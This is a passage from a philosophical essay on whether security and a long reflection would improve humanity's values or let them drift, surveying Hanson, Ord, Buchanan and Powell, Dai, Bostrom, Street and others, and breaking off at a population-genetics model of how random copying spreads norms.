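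MacAskill has nevertheless become more hopeful about the future as a whole. In *What We Owe the Future* he put its expected value, given survival, at less than one per cent of what it might be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. The main hope in the essay is that groups with different values will bargain with one another, and it does not expect most people to agree. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), also by MacAskill, treats the long reflection as only one proposal for a society on track for a near-best future. It suggests that such a society should arrange its deliberations "so that better arguments and ideas win out over time". On this view, people need to build the conditions under which good reasons prevail, as well as having safety and time.

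### Why safety might widen moral concern

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an explanation of how safety could improve values. They focus mainly on inclusive morality, which extends moral consideration to strangers, foreigners, people of other races and animals. They argue against writers who think that evolution made humans tribal and that moral concern is now reaching its natural limits.

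Buchanan and Powell think that exclusive morality, with its distrust of outsiders and indifference to their interests, is a defence similar to the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so a flea that grows it only when necessary does better than one that always grows it. In Buchanan and Powell's view, exclusive morality develops when people grow up among signs that once accompanied danger from other groups, such as raids, competition for scarce resources and infectious disease. Humans also learn about outsiders from what others tell them. This lets them learn of dangers without experiencing them, but they can also learn to fear groups that pose no threat.

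Hostility also has disadvantages, because a group that treats every stranger as an enemy loses trade, marriages and allies. Early humans had some opportunities for all three, so selection would have favoured people who could be hostile or cooperative as circumstances required. Buchanan and Powell call this capacity a toggle, though they add that a dial may be a better comparison because moralities can be inclusive in some ways and exclusive in others. Their argument requires only that people have this capacity, not that it is an adaptation.

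Buchanan and Powell also compare chimpanzees and bonobos. Chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, raid neighbouring groups and kill their members. Bonobos have plentiful food that stays in one place, and their groups get on fairly peacefully. But Buchanan and Powell think bonobos became peaceful through genetic evolution after separating from chimpanzees, so the comparison illustrates what abundance can do to a species over a very long time. It is less helpful for the claim about humans, which is that the same genes produce different moralities within one or a few generations.

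They support that claim with several kinds of evidence. The biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that cultures with more infectious disease tend to be more xenophobic and more attached to their own group. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in many societies play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Xenophobia also tends to rise in severe economic downturns, and people in failed states and war zones become more attached to their own group and more hostile to others. The condemnation of slavery and the legal protection of animals became widespread only after productivity began to rise rapidly in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century.

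Most of this evidence is correlational, and countries with a lot of infectious disease differ from others in many ways. The ultimatum game measures fairness about money, which falls short of recognizing a stranger's rights. Its results are also evidence about markets more than about safety, and markets are a form of competition. Still, evidence from different fields points the same way. The downturns and wars matter most because attitudes got worse when conditions did. A slow trend towards inclusion that happened to coincide with growing wealth would not explain that.

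### What safety did for the abolitionists

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning it is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. They do not think safety alone produces it. Their main example is the British campaign against slavery. Abolitionists arranged speaking tours and paid for books in which freed slaves publicly demonstrated their rationality, to answer the claim that Africans lacked the reason needed for natural rights. They sent artists onto slave ships under false pretences to draw the conditions below deck, then distributed copies widely. They also gave clergymen ready-made sermons. These methods depended on printing, a recent rise in literacy, freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion.

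This answers part of Hanson's complaint that he can rarely find the new argument that supposedly changed people's minds. The abolitionists did not need a new argument, because many people in Britain already held principles that condemned slavery. The campaign gave them evidence about what slaves were like and what was happening to them. On this account, attitudes changed because an old argument, combined with new facts, reached people who were comfortable enough to act on it. The campaign persuaded people with reasons, although it also used publicity techniques that would have worked for a bad cause.

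But in this example, British households had become richer and physically safer while their country still had powerful rivals. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, during the war with Napoleon. So the case supports the view that people become more generous when they are less afraid of hunger, disease and violence, but it shows little about what happens when a whole culture has no competitors. A long reflection would bring both household security and freedom from rival cultures, and Hanson's argument concerns the second.

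A safe society can keep the morals of a dangerous one for generations unless something else displaces them. Buchanan and Powell give the American South as an example. Herders settled much of it, and herding peoples in lawless regions often develop a code of honour in which a man answers theft or insult with violence, because there are no police to protect him. The code remained strong in the twentieth-century South, where it was arguably no longer useful. Buchanan and Powell think it has weakened partly because Northerners have moved there.

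Buchanan and Powell also argue that inclusive gains erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have, and that leaders sometimes have an interest in spreading that belief. They say it is not inevitable "or perhaps even probable" that the recent trend will last. Their theory therefore supports Ord's view that security comes first, but it does not show that three thousand years of progress will continue once people are secure.

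### Calling it progress

A critic could accept that security makes people more inclusive and still ask why that counts as progress. In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard notes that the book takes inclusive morality to be better, at least for the most part, and then explains when it spreads. Gibbard agrees that it is better, and thinks moral progress since the Enlightenment has been substantial. But explaining when inclusive morality spreads does not show that it is better. If safety makes people inclusive as reliably as it keeps water fleas unarmoured, people would become inclusive whether or not inclusion was correct, so their approval of it would be weak evidence that it is.

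Hanson explains the end of slavery as a return to forager attitudes under wealth and peace. His theory is similar to Buchanan and Powell's and has the same limitation, but the two differ about where those attitudes came from. Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that organized war was common in societies without states, which counts against the picture of peaceful foragers, and they think that early human conditions mostly favoured exclusive morality. They see widely inclusive morality as new, something people developed using an old capacity once conditions allowed it. If they are right about the past, Hanson can't explain the widening of moral concern simply as a return to forager attitudes.

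Buchanan and Powell defend inclusive values without first assuming that inclusion is good. They cite psychological research that links attitudes that exclude outsiders to closed-mindedness, dogmatism and fear of uncertainty, which make it harder for people to examine their assumptions or notice contradictions in their beliefs. If threat makes people reason worse, then the judgements of safe people deserve more trust on moral questions generally, including whether outsiders matter. This is probably the best argument for expecting reflection to go better in a secure civilization. One weakness is that the study they cite for the link is about political conservatism, and critics may suspect that it assumes the values in dispute. Safety could also work against clear thinking, because safe people have less to lose by reasoning badly.

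Gibbard finds a further gap in Buchanan and Powell's theory, which gives much of the credit to open-ended normativity, their term for the ability to identify, scrutinize and modify the norms one follows. Scrutiny could make norms worse as well as better, and Gibbard thinks the theory needs to explain why some moral thoughts convince people and others don't. He suggests that much of the answer is the force of asking how you would feel if someone did the same to you. Asking this pushes people towards counting the interests of those affected by their actions, but it doesn't obviously help them decide how many people there should be, or what a good life consists of once nobody is harming anyone.

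The theory therefore implies a partial limit on drift. As long as people feel safe, their psychology inclines them towards wider moral concern, which would make it harder for changes in fashion to narrow that concern. Values that safety doesn't affect in this way could still drift.

### Is drift one of the traps?

Ord proposes that people remove the traps first and reflect afterwards. If Hanson is right, one trap can't be removed first, because it appears only when everything else is safe. Forethought describes two possible obstacles to a good future that resemble this trap. In one, evolutionary forces determine the future without anyone choosing it, even though most people want something else. In the other, people adopt ideas that spread very easily and discourage further change, so a society that has adopted them can't easily abandon them.

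In his 2026 replies under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord accepts that the long reflection could contain traps. He expects them to be "slow moving enough that one can learn about them and avoid them" as the process goes on. He also grants that the idea of removing all the traps before reflecting is a simplification.

Slow change gives people time to respond if they have a fixed point to measure it from. Villagers can watch the sea advance over fifty years and move their houses. But when values change, the people who would have to notice are changing too. Suppose each generation keeps 99 per cent of its parents' values and replaces the rest, and nothing lost ever comes back. No generation would see a dramatic break with the one before. About two-thirds of the original values would remain after a thousand years, or forty generations, but less than 2 per cent would remain after ten thousand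 years.

Written records can solve the problem of change that is too gradual to see, but they do much less about change that people welcome. A literate civilization could read what its ancestors thought, as Ord does when he compares centuries, and discover that its values had moved a long way. It would still have to decide whether the movement was a fault. Its readers would find some of their ancestors' values quaint and others appalling, as modern readers do with the values of the sixteenth century, whether the change had come from good reasons or from fashion.

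Social pressure makes the second problem harder. Forethought observes that it is easy to overlook ways the world has become morally worse, because pointing them out means defending a view that is now unpopular or even taboo. Moral successes are easier to talk about. People would defend such a trap, and those who noticed it first would look like reactionaries.

Factory farming is a useful test, because Ord and Forethought both regard it as a wrong that arose recently. It did not exist in 1900, and Forethought estimates that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. As Ord says, many people noticed this and began to campaign against it. To that extent he is right that people can learn about a trap while they are in it, but they have not escaped this one. Meat consumption grew enormously as the criticism spread, because factory farming gives most people something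 they want and its victims can't object. The problem was also easy to notice, since the suffering is visible to anyone who looks. A slow change in what people think suffering is, or in whose suffering they think matters, would be much harder to notice.

One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposed using the values of humanity in 2026 as a fixed standard for judging later values. If almost everyone came to want something that people in 2026 would have hated, this would be a sign that some all-consuming ideology had taken over. The reader acknowledged that earlier civilizations using this rule might have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. The proposal might be useful as a prompt to re-examine new values, but treating it as a limit would prevent the corrections that the reflection is meant to produce.

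### Wei Dai's doubts about the people doing the reflecting

Dai offered the Long Self-Correction as an alternative to both a pause in AI development and the long reflection. Dai thinks the name "long reflection" suggests that humans have mainly lacked time to think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans have deeper flaws that would take a long process to fix and may never be fixed.

Several of the flaws concern the ability to reason about values. None of the main moral theories seems workable to Dai, and people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize how bad they are. Dai's examples include FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder had promised to give away a fortune, and the early years of MIRI, an institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Dai thinks both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own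 philosophical and strategic competence for granted. Plausible arguments can also mislead people, as they misled the followers of Ayn Rand's Objectivism and of dialectical materialism.

Dai thinks another flaw is that human morality is in practice a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful philosophy. This is close to Hanson's theory of fashion. Much of what people want is also positional, like power and rank, so one person can gain it only if another loses. Safety and time don't remove these motives. If people win status by taking impressive moral positions whether or not the positions are sound, a longer reflection gives them more time to compete for status.

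Dai's readers disagreed about how bad this is. One thought the low status of philosophy might serve a purpose, since a culture that honoured reflection most would get little else done, and status may be what motivates most people to do anything. Another, more pessimistic than Dai, attributed moral progress to technology, arguing that cameras following every public figure have made it more rewarding to look kind, and that machines doing the work slaves once did have made it easier to be kind. On that view the improvement is shallow, and nothing guarantees more of it. The point about machines fits Buchanan and Powell's theory well. It also implies that progress would stop where being good still requires a large sacrifice, and this reader cited the treatment of animals as evidence that it has.

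Ord was sympathetic to most of Dai's list. He agreed that people would have to remedy such failings before making major irreversible decisions, and said he had not explicitly thought about many of them when he wrote *The Precipice*. He sees this work as part of the long reflection. He was less sure about the charge that humans are bad at philosophy, because he does not know how to make that claim meaningful. He pointed out that people can be bad at chess compared with a better player, but there is nobody to compare humanity's philosophy with.

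Dai and Ord disagree about the order of events. Dai thinks that humanity can be secure only once the correction is mostly complete. Until then, flawed people might settle into views that lead to the wrong destination, or become overconfident and end the process too early. Either mistake could destroy the future's potential as surely as a war. Ord would still "put out the current fires" and build good defences before stopping to think. He worries less than Dai about a bad start because he does not want a formal structure that could lock in the error.

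Ord and Dai base their hopes on the same past progress, which Dai calls mysterious. Dai wants to preserve the environment in which that progress seems to have happened, but if nobody knows what caused it, nobody knows which parts of the environment to preserve. Another reader suggested that ideas improved as they passed through a large network of people who had different blind spots and could correct one another. A secure civilization could keep such a network. But if progress also required rivalry between cultures, the security that Ord wants first would remove part of what Dai wants to preserve.

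### Would the reflection ever end?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson first objects that irreversible change is common. Many small choices, each of which people could undo, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks it would amount to world government.

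People living under that government would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could veto the end, and the regime might continue forever. The people who must decide when the reflection has succeeded would hold values that the reflection had given them. This is an argument about value drift, made three years before Hanson published his main essay on the subject.

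Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already raised several of these worries. He doubts that people could keep such a project going for ten thousand years, and thinks that trying would require authoritarian institutions to stop individuals and groups from acting in their own interests. If they managed it, he asks in a passage Hanson quotes, "why would we ever want to stop?" He also doubts that there is a single best future for them to discover.

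Stocker's most interesting objection is that people can't solve moral philosophy without practical experience. If moral understanding has to come from particular situations, a society that removes the difficult ones also removes a source of learning. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* gave the example of a teenager who is certain they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and discovers in the first month of work that it was a mistake. More thinking at school might not have revealed this. The reader concluded that society should take small steps, see what happens after each one, and then deliberate about the next.

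Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man. Neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until someone proves it safe or until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as settling the galaxy, until people judged the risk of each low enough. Meanwhile, Ord would have society develop many narrower and safer tools. In the passages Hanson quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord also warns that a politically uniform world state could lock in bad values, and he prefers the "bare minimum" of binding international rules.

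This answers much of Stocker's objection. People in Ord's version would still fall ill, raise children, start businesses and try new ways of living, and they could learn from all of it. But they wouldn't experience a culture failing because of its values, which Hanson thinks is the kind of lesson that mattered most. MacAskill's migration and charter cities might provide a milder form of that experience.

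Ord's reply also makes world government less likely, since banning a few technologies is more like arms control than like halting all change. But Hanson's first observation still applies. If ordinary change continues, small choices will keep adding up to large and practically irreversible ones, and some of these will be changes in values. The lighter the restrictions, the less the long reflection protects against drift. Deciding on each radical step separately avoids a single vote on ending the whole reflection. People would still have to decide whether to expand to other stars, though, and by then their civilization might have spent several thousand years learning to be content at home.

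## Whether surviving values are better values

A civilization that stops competing loses a guide to correct values only if adaptive values tend to be correct. Some writers doubt this because they think competition destroys much of what makes life worth living, so a civilization may be safer without it. Others doubt it because they think there are no correct values for a civilization to drift away from.

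### Competition as a threat to what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution will keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and science. One objection is that the past record may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone there could think about its origins. All the thinkers would live on the remaining planets and, like us, would look back on an unbroken run of success. They could learn almost nothing from that history about how likely their success was. Members of a surviving culture face a similar problem when they take its survival as proof that its values were sound.

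Bostrom's other objection is that competition may stop rewarding the things people care about. People evolved a taste for jokes, music and friendship because such tastes helped their ancestors, but they may not always help. Bostrom imagines a population of uploads, human minds that run as software and can copy themselves almost instantly. An upload competing for work finds it cheaper to hire a specialized module for arithmetic than to know arithmetic, and later hires others to choose its words and run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. If the most efficient arrangement turns out to be a web of modules with no conscious minds, society would be rich and intricate, but nobody would enjoy the wealth. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious, but the fittest way of life is endless repetitive work.

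One reason for hope is that animals and people often advertise their fitness through extravagant displays with no practical use, such as a peacock's tail, so future minds might keep writing poetry to show they have resources to spare. Bostrom doubts this because minds that copy themselves need not attract mates, and an auditor might inspect a mind directly, much as lenders today check bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches. Some extravagant displays also have no value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

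These scenarios are speculative, and Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for dismissing them. But his point that surviving values aren't necessarily better doesn't depend on exotic technology. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but hardly anyone would think the world had improved.

Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition has already led humanity to an outcome few people would have chosen. Farming got more food from a given area than foraging did, so farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win when they fought over land. Over thousands of years foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, although early farmers had poorer diets and more disease. Hanson credits this transition to cultural selection, which can therefore work as he wants and still leave people worse fed and sicker for a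 very long time.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A future can also include competition without being evolutionary, because people can set up markets and elections on purpose. To avoid an evolutionary future, humanity would probably need at least one of three conditions. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent states could coordinate without a world government, as they did to limit the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as some foragers on the Andaman Islands probably could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

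If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If we give each condition an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least one in eight. If we instead give each about a 79 per cent chance, that minimum falls below 1 per cent. The true figure could be above the minimum, since a world government might collapse or never use its power, or below it, since the formula leaves out extinction.

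Assadi also doubts that the present lull in competition will last. Wealth per person can't grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, and if population catches up, people will again have little beyond what they need to survive. Technology also now changes too fast for any set of institutions to win out before conditions change again. Hanson cites the same speed as one reason selection no longer keeps values adaptive. If technological change slows, selection might catch up, and a civilization hoping to reflect for ten thousand years would have to hold selection off for most of that time.

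Fitness and goodness may still be related. Assadi points out that the world contains many good things and is largely the product of evolution, but that a perfect correlation between fitness and goodness would need a separate argument. A more optimistic book, *Moral Teleology*, argues that cultural evolution does drive societies toward moral improvement, provided they have the right mechanisms and institutions. On that view, competition might not help without them.

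### Choosing instead of competing

The proposed remedies for unwanted competition tend to create the situation that worries Hanson. If competition is leading to a terrible outcome, Bostrom argues, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a widespread moral code that people reliably enforce. It could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidize minds that still enjoy things. An ordinary state that tried this would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He leaves open whether people should try to create one now.

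But Hanson expects the values of a power without rivals to drift. Bostrom sees part of this problem, warning that those who enjoy life for its own sake may change their preferences over the ages or fail to pass them on. He relies on the singleton's internal policies to prevent this, which assumes that the values of the people making those policies don't drift too. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson considers a civilization that uses a strong central government to keep its values fixed. He expects it to rot slowly, keeping its old values while its influence declines. Assadi sees a different danger, that a world government could become a tyranny with no freer country left to compare it with.

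Some writers use the term "choice transition" for the point at which deliberate choice takes over from blind forces. On their account, physics, biological evolution and early cultural evolution each gave rise to the next without foresight. People made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, and followed useful taboos without knowing what they were for. People today can foresee some distant consequences, care about them to some degree and coordinate a little. A group with enough power that did all three much better could decide which new forces to release, and might keep that ability indefinitely. A liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate might be such a group, so it would not have to be a single ruler.

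This answers the claim that only competition can steer a civilization, but it doesn't show that the steering would be good. Writers who use the term present it as neutral about values. A long reflection would be natural after such a transition, but so would locking in whatever the winners already believed. If the people choosing got their values from fashion, their deliberate choices would make those fashions permanent.

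### Street's argument about what selection can show

Competition might have given people roughly correct values in the past, even if it is dangerous in future. Realists believe that some truths about value hold whatever anyone thinks or would think after reflection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that realists will struggle to explain how competition could have given people values that roughly match those truths.

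Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. They could in principle have thought that plants matter more than people, or that they should scream at purple things, but creatures with such attitudes would have left fewer descendants. If humans had evolved to live like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father, human morality would presumably look different. Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response. People inherited these tendencies rather than full moral judgements, and the tendencies then shaped what they came to believe.

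A realist has to say how selection's influence on our values relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, our values could match the facts only by luck, and most of them are probably wrong. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths, as it favoured ancestors who could see predators. Street thinks this fails as a scientific explanation. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and had more surviving children as a result. Saying that the belief was also true adds nothing to this explanation. Nor does an appeal to moral truth help explain beliefs that many people now reject, such as the widespread tendency to think that outsiders matter less. A simple evolutionary explanation covers those beliefs just as well as the ones we keep.

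One reply is that people could use reason to correct values that selection has distorted. In an example from an essay in Nautilus, a person believes that it is wrong to deny girls an education, and holds this belief because sex is irrelevant to the ability to learn and the harm is serious. Street accepts that reflection has greatly altered what people value. But reflection tests some value judgements by means of others, in this case the judgement that thwarting people's interests is a serious harm. If selection distorted all the value judgements people started with, they are using distorted judgements to test one another. For a realist, this is as much a problem for Ord's hopes as for Hanson's, since even ten thousand years of reflection would have to start from those judgements.

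Street's argument is about genes rather than the cultures Hanson discusses, but she notes that a similar dilemma arises for any sufficiently powerful cause of our values that scientists can explain without mentioning moral truth. Selection between cultures seems to qualify, because a norm of hard work can spread by making societies richer and stronger whether or not hard work is good. Fashion qualifies even more clearly. Hanson explains moral confidence this way in *Beware Moral Confidence*, where he says that it helps the members of a culture fight rival cultures. If so, competition would have made people confident in their morals whether or not those morals were right.

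For a realist who accepts that selection has distorted our values, weaker selection means less further distortion, but it doesn't move values toward the truth. The values that selection has already shaped remain, though other influences may now change them more easily.

Random drift makes a society's values worse, on average, only if those values are better than chance to begin with. If a society has the right answer to eighty of a hundred yes-or-no moral questions, and fashion reverses ten answers picked at random, it can expect to lose eight correct answers and gain two, which leaves it with seventy-four. A society that began with fifty right would expect to lose five and gain five. How the values came to be better than chance doesn't matter, so someone who thinks argument produced them has as much reason to fear drift as someone who credits competition between cultures. A sceptic who thinks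 present values are no better than chance has no reason to expect drift to make them worse.

One realist reply, from Skarsaune (2011) in *Darwin and moral realism*, is that the dilemma creates no new problem for realists, whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If they are, selection gave people many true beliefs about value without anyone detecting moral facts, because it made people enjoy what helped them survive and hate what injured them. If they are not, most of what people believe about value is mistaken, and a realist should accept that conclusion. This seems to me a partial answer at best, because it leaves a realist unable to tell which case is the actual one. But if pleasure is good, the reply also matters for drift, because the capacity for pleasure and pain is mostly genetic and so would not vanish when cultures stopped competing.

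A more useful reply for Hanson would be that moral facts affect how well cultures do in competition with each other. The philosophers Sterelny and Fraser appeal to facts about how cooperation benefits people who live together. Cultures that got those facts wrong would presumably have done worse, so survival would be some evidence of moral truth. A blog post, *Morality and evolution 2 moral facts*, objects that these are facts about means to an end. A society that values cooperation will probably build better science and engineering than one in which everyone looks after themselves, but this shows that cooperation is useful, not that it is right. Cultures have also cooperated effectively to conquer their neighbours.

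### Hanson's answer: values have to last

Hanson can concede nearly all of this. His main reason in *Our Big Oops* for caring about adaptiveness is that maladaptive lineages disappear and can achieve nothing further. This reason does not depend on survival being a sign of merit.

Values therefore have to be adaptive to last. Similarly, a hospital that can't cover its costs will close and stop treating patients, but the most profitable hospital isn't necessarily the best one. Adaptiveness determines which cultures can last, but not which of those is most worth having.

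The constraint rules out more when competition is fiercer. Among Bostrom's uploads, any effort spent on music is a handicap, and eventually only the most efficient workers remain. A culture without rivals just has to avoid dying out, which leaves room for music, care of the old and much else. To that extent, security helps people keep what they value, even on Hanson's own terms. Hanson would reply that safe cultures drift into values that don't meet even this looser requirement. He expects population and the economy to peak and decline, and small, fertile religious groups to then take over, grow rich and peaceful, and start to drift too.

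In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson allows that some arrangements might reward reproduction and other values together, but he thinks they would be hard to maintain for long. This doubt is about practicality, so the other values could still be the ones that matter.

In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, Hanson goes further and names Darwinian adaptiveness as his usual standard for judging moral truth. He argues that conscience comes mostly from our genes and the people who raised us, so a strong moral feeling mainly shows that a view has passed a test of time. If adaptiveness is the standard of truth, then values that selection no longer keeps adaptive are by definition no longer close to correct, and the disputed step needs no further defence. But by that standard, the plague that kills all the mammals is a moral success, at least for the germs. Hanson has said elsewhere that critics could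 raise a similar objection to any concrete account of what is good. He may be right, but not every account implies that the plague is a success. Adaptiveness is much easier to defend as a constraint on values than as the standard of moral truth, and the constraint is enough to support his warning.

In *Moral Compromise*, Hanson describes a talk to 75 bright teenagers, many of whom were horrified at the idea of letting cultures differ on slavery, war or democracy for the sake of variety. They could consistently agree that a culture must survive and still reject some ways of improving its chances. How much people should give up so that the rest of their values last is a moral question that adaptiveness can't settle.

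### If there are no correct values

Phil Goetz, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, argues in *Value evolution* that values evolve as biological traits do, becoming more adaptive without becoming better or approaching any endpoint. He challenges readers to describe a history that would lead a whole society to believe, for a hundred years, that its ancestors' values were better than its own, without adopting them. He thinks this is impossible because a society that judged the older values better would already hold them. People will therefore see progress whatever happens, so their impression of progress is not evidence that it occurred.

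Goetz also denies that reflection produced moral advances. He thinks people adopt them when they become profitable for those in power. The northern United States turned against slavery, he says, because a short growing season made it cheaper to hire workers when needed than to keep slaves all year. His readers pointed out that several tropical colonies abolished slavery well before the United States did, that factories can use labour all year, and that nobody automated cotton picking on a large scale until the mid-twentieth century. Even if Goetz were right, his theory would not show that values were adaptive in Hanson's sense, because what profits those in power may not benefit the whole culture.

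The argument about evidence is stronger, but it proves less than Goetz thinks. It shows that a society's approval of its own values is poor evidence that they have improved, but it doesn't rule out other evidence. Before their values change, people can discover that a value they hold rests on a factual mistake or conflicts with something they care about more. One reader pointed out that the ancient Greeks and Hindus believed in moral decline. Another replied that they may have thought their ancestors were better at living up to the same standards, not that their ancestors had better standards.

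Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, thinks both stories are true, but of different values. Some changes gave benefits to people who had gone without them, as the end of slavery did. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone in history would have agreed that it is better for someone not to be a slave if they would gain from freedom and society would lose nothing. Defenders of slavery mostly claimed that slaves were better off as they were, or that people who mattered more needed their labour. Other changes did not extend benefits in this way. Modern people see less of their second cousins than their ancestors did, and they let courts settle insults that their ancestors would have avenged. Cultures also differ in how they balance pride with humility, or honesty with tact, and Armstrong sees no reason to think that the balance is improving. He expects the first kind of change to continue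 as knowledge and wealth grow, and values of the second kind to drift.

Wei Dai challenged both sides of this division. Dai suggested that the weakening of family ties may have had a direction, since strong local loyalties encourage nepotism and organized crime, and evolution may have favoured cultures that kept them in check. Dai also argued that if there are no independent moral facts, slavery was a value too, because slave owners simply gave their own welfare more weight than that of their slaves. Armstrong answered that people who value family life also want it for other families, and that he saw nothing similar in slavery, though he granted that racism could be a basic value. Dai then quoted American Civil War-era speeches warning Southerners who owned no slaves that abolition would take away their rank above black people, which some of them apparently valued for itself.

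Dai's challenge is a strong one. Armstrong's question about slavery gets a nearly unanimous answer only because it stipulates that society loses nothing, and in practice the owner always loses a slave. Calling abolition an improvement requires saying that the owner's loss counts for less than the slave's gain, which a committed slave owner would deny. The challenge does not undermine the part of the change that depended on facts. Many defenders of slavery made false claims about what slaves were like and how they fared, and correcting such claims should move people in the same direction whatever their culture. Values can drift more freely where no factual mistake is involved, as with honour or tact.

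### What drift could still cost

One of Armstrong's readers concluded that if no direction of change in values is better than another, later people's values can differ from ours without being worse. Someone who denies that there are correct values might infer that drift is harmless.

Present people care about what happens after their deaths, and they can lose something when values change even if there is no independent fact about which values are better. A person who values friendship will object to having descendants who are indifferent to it, even if those descendants would be perfectly content. But every generation can make this objection, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer our values to any other generation's except that they are ours.

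Drift can also carry people away from what they would endorse on reflection. Street rejects realism but still thinks people can be wrong about value. On the kind of view she describes, someone who gives outsiders less consideration is mistaken if that judgement would not survive scrutiny in light of their other values. A whole society could go wrong in this way. Suppose its members would prefer families with two children if they thought carefully about women's health and freedom, but having six becomes fashionable and nobody thinks it through. They have then made a mistake by their own standards. A reader of *Value evolution* made the related point that working out what present people would want if they had time to think is quite different from predicting what later people will want.

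Surviving values and better values can differ after a long reflection, because drift can change the standard people use to judge values as well as the values themselves. Street discusses an account on which a person's good is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. In Street's example, Ann would want a long life, so a long life is part of her good. If Ann's attitudes change enough that she would no longer want this even with full information, it stops being part of her good, and she has made no mistake. A civilization whose basic attitudes drifted for ten thousand years could be in the same position. Its members might reflect without error and reach values that the people who began the reflection would have rejected after equally careful thought.

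One could fix the standard by defining "good" as what people alive now would endorse. Street points out that people with other attitudes could define it by their own, and the two groups would then mean different things by "good". Ord's fallback goal, the answer that "we" would converge on under ideal reflection, therefore requires deciding who "we" are. Drift along the way can ruin the reflection if "we" are the people who begin it, but drift in basic attitudes may not count as a failure if "we" are the people who finish it.

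## How strong chance is against selection and against reasons

In the village of ten couples who copy one another at random, chance soon determines which norm everyone holds. It is less obvious that chance could do this among eight billion people. Hanson's argument doesn't depend entirely on chance, but for values to end up almost anywhere, as he describes, some source of randomness must be strong enough to change everyone's values. Models from population genetics give some idea of how strong it would have to be. Nobody has measured their inputs for moral values, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

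### Copying at random

The basic model extends the village to any fixed number of people, N. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, applies it to guests choosing among five restaurants. The guests know nothing about the food, so they are more likely to enter a restaurant the more people it already has, and they leave at random. In the simulation, the restaurants become unequally popular, and the most popular one changes during the evening. So before concluding that a restaurant is full because of its cooking, one should check how full copying alone could have made it.

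Suppose two norms each have half the population. In one generation of random copying, the change in either norm's share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. The table starts from this even split and counts ten thousand years as four hundred generations.

| People copying at random | Typical change in one generation | Typical change in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 percentage points | One norm has taken over |
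| 100 | 5 points | One norm has usually taken over |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| 1 million | 0.05 points | 1 point |
| 8 billion | 0.0006 points | 0.01 points |

A generation may be the wrong unit of time for measuring drift, because people learn from one another much more often than they are born or die, as Billiard and Alvergne (2017) point out in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*. But even if each of eight billion people copied somebody new every day for ten thousand years, chance would typically change the share of people who hold a value by only about one percentage point.

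A large population eventually drifts as far as a small one, but more slowly. *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of the model in which, in a population of N people, it takes about 2N generations on average before everyone's variant traces back to a single individual. For the village, that is under five hundred years. For eight billion people, it is about 400 billion years, far longer than any proposed period of reflection. So if people copy one another independently, chance in who copies whom can't noticeably move the values of billions.

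### When a small advantage counts

Norms are rarely exactly equal in their power to spread. Suppose one person adopts a new norm that others are slightly more likely to copy than the old one. A formula from the geneticists Malécot and Kimura gives the probability P that the new norm eventually replaces the old one everywhere:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

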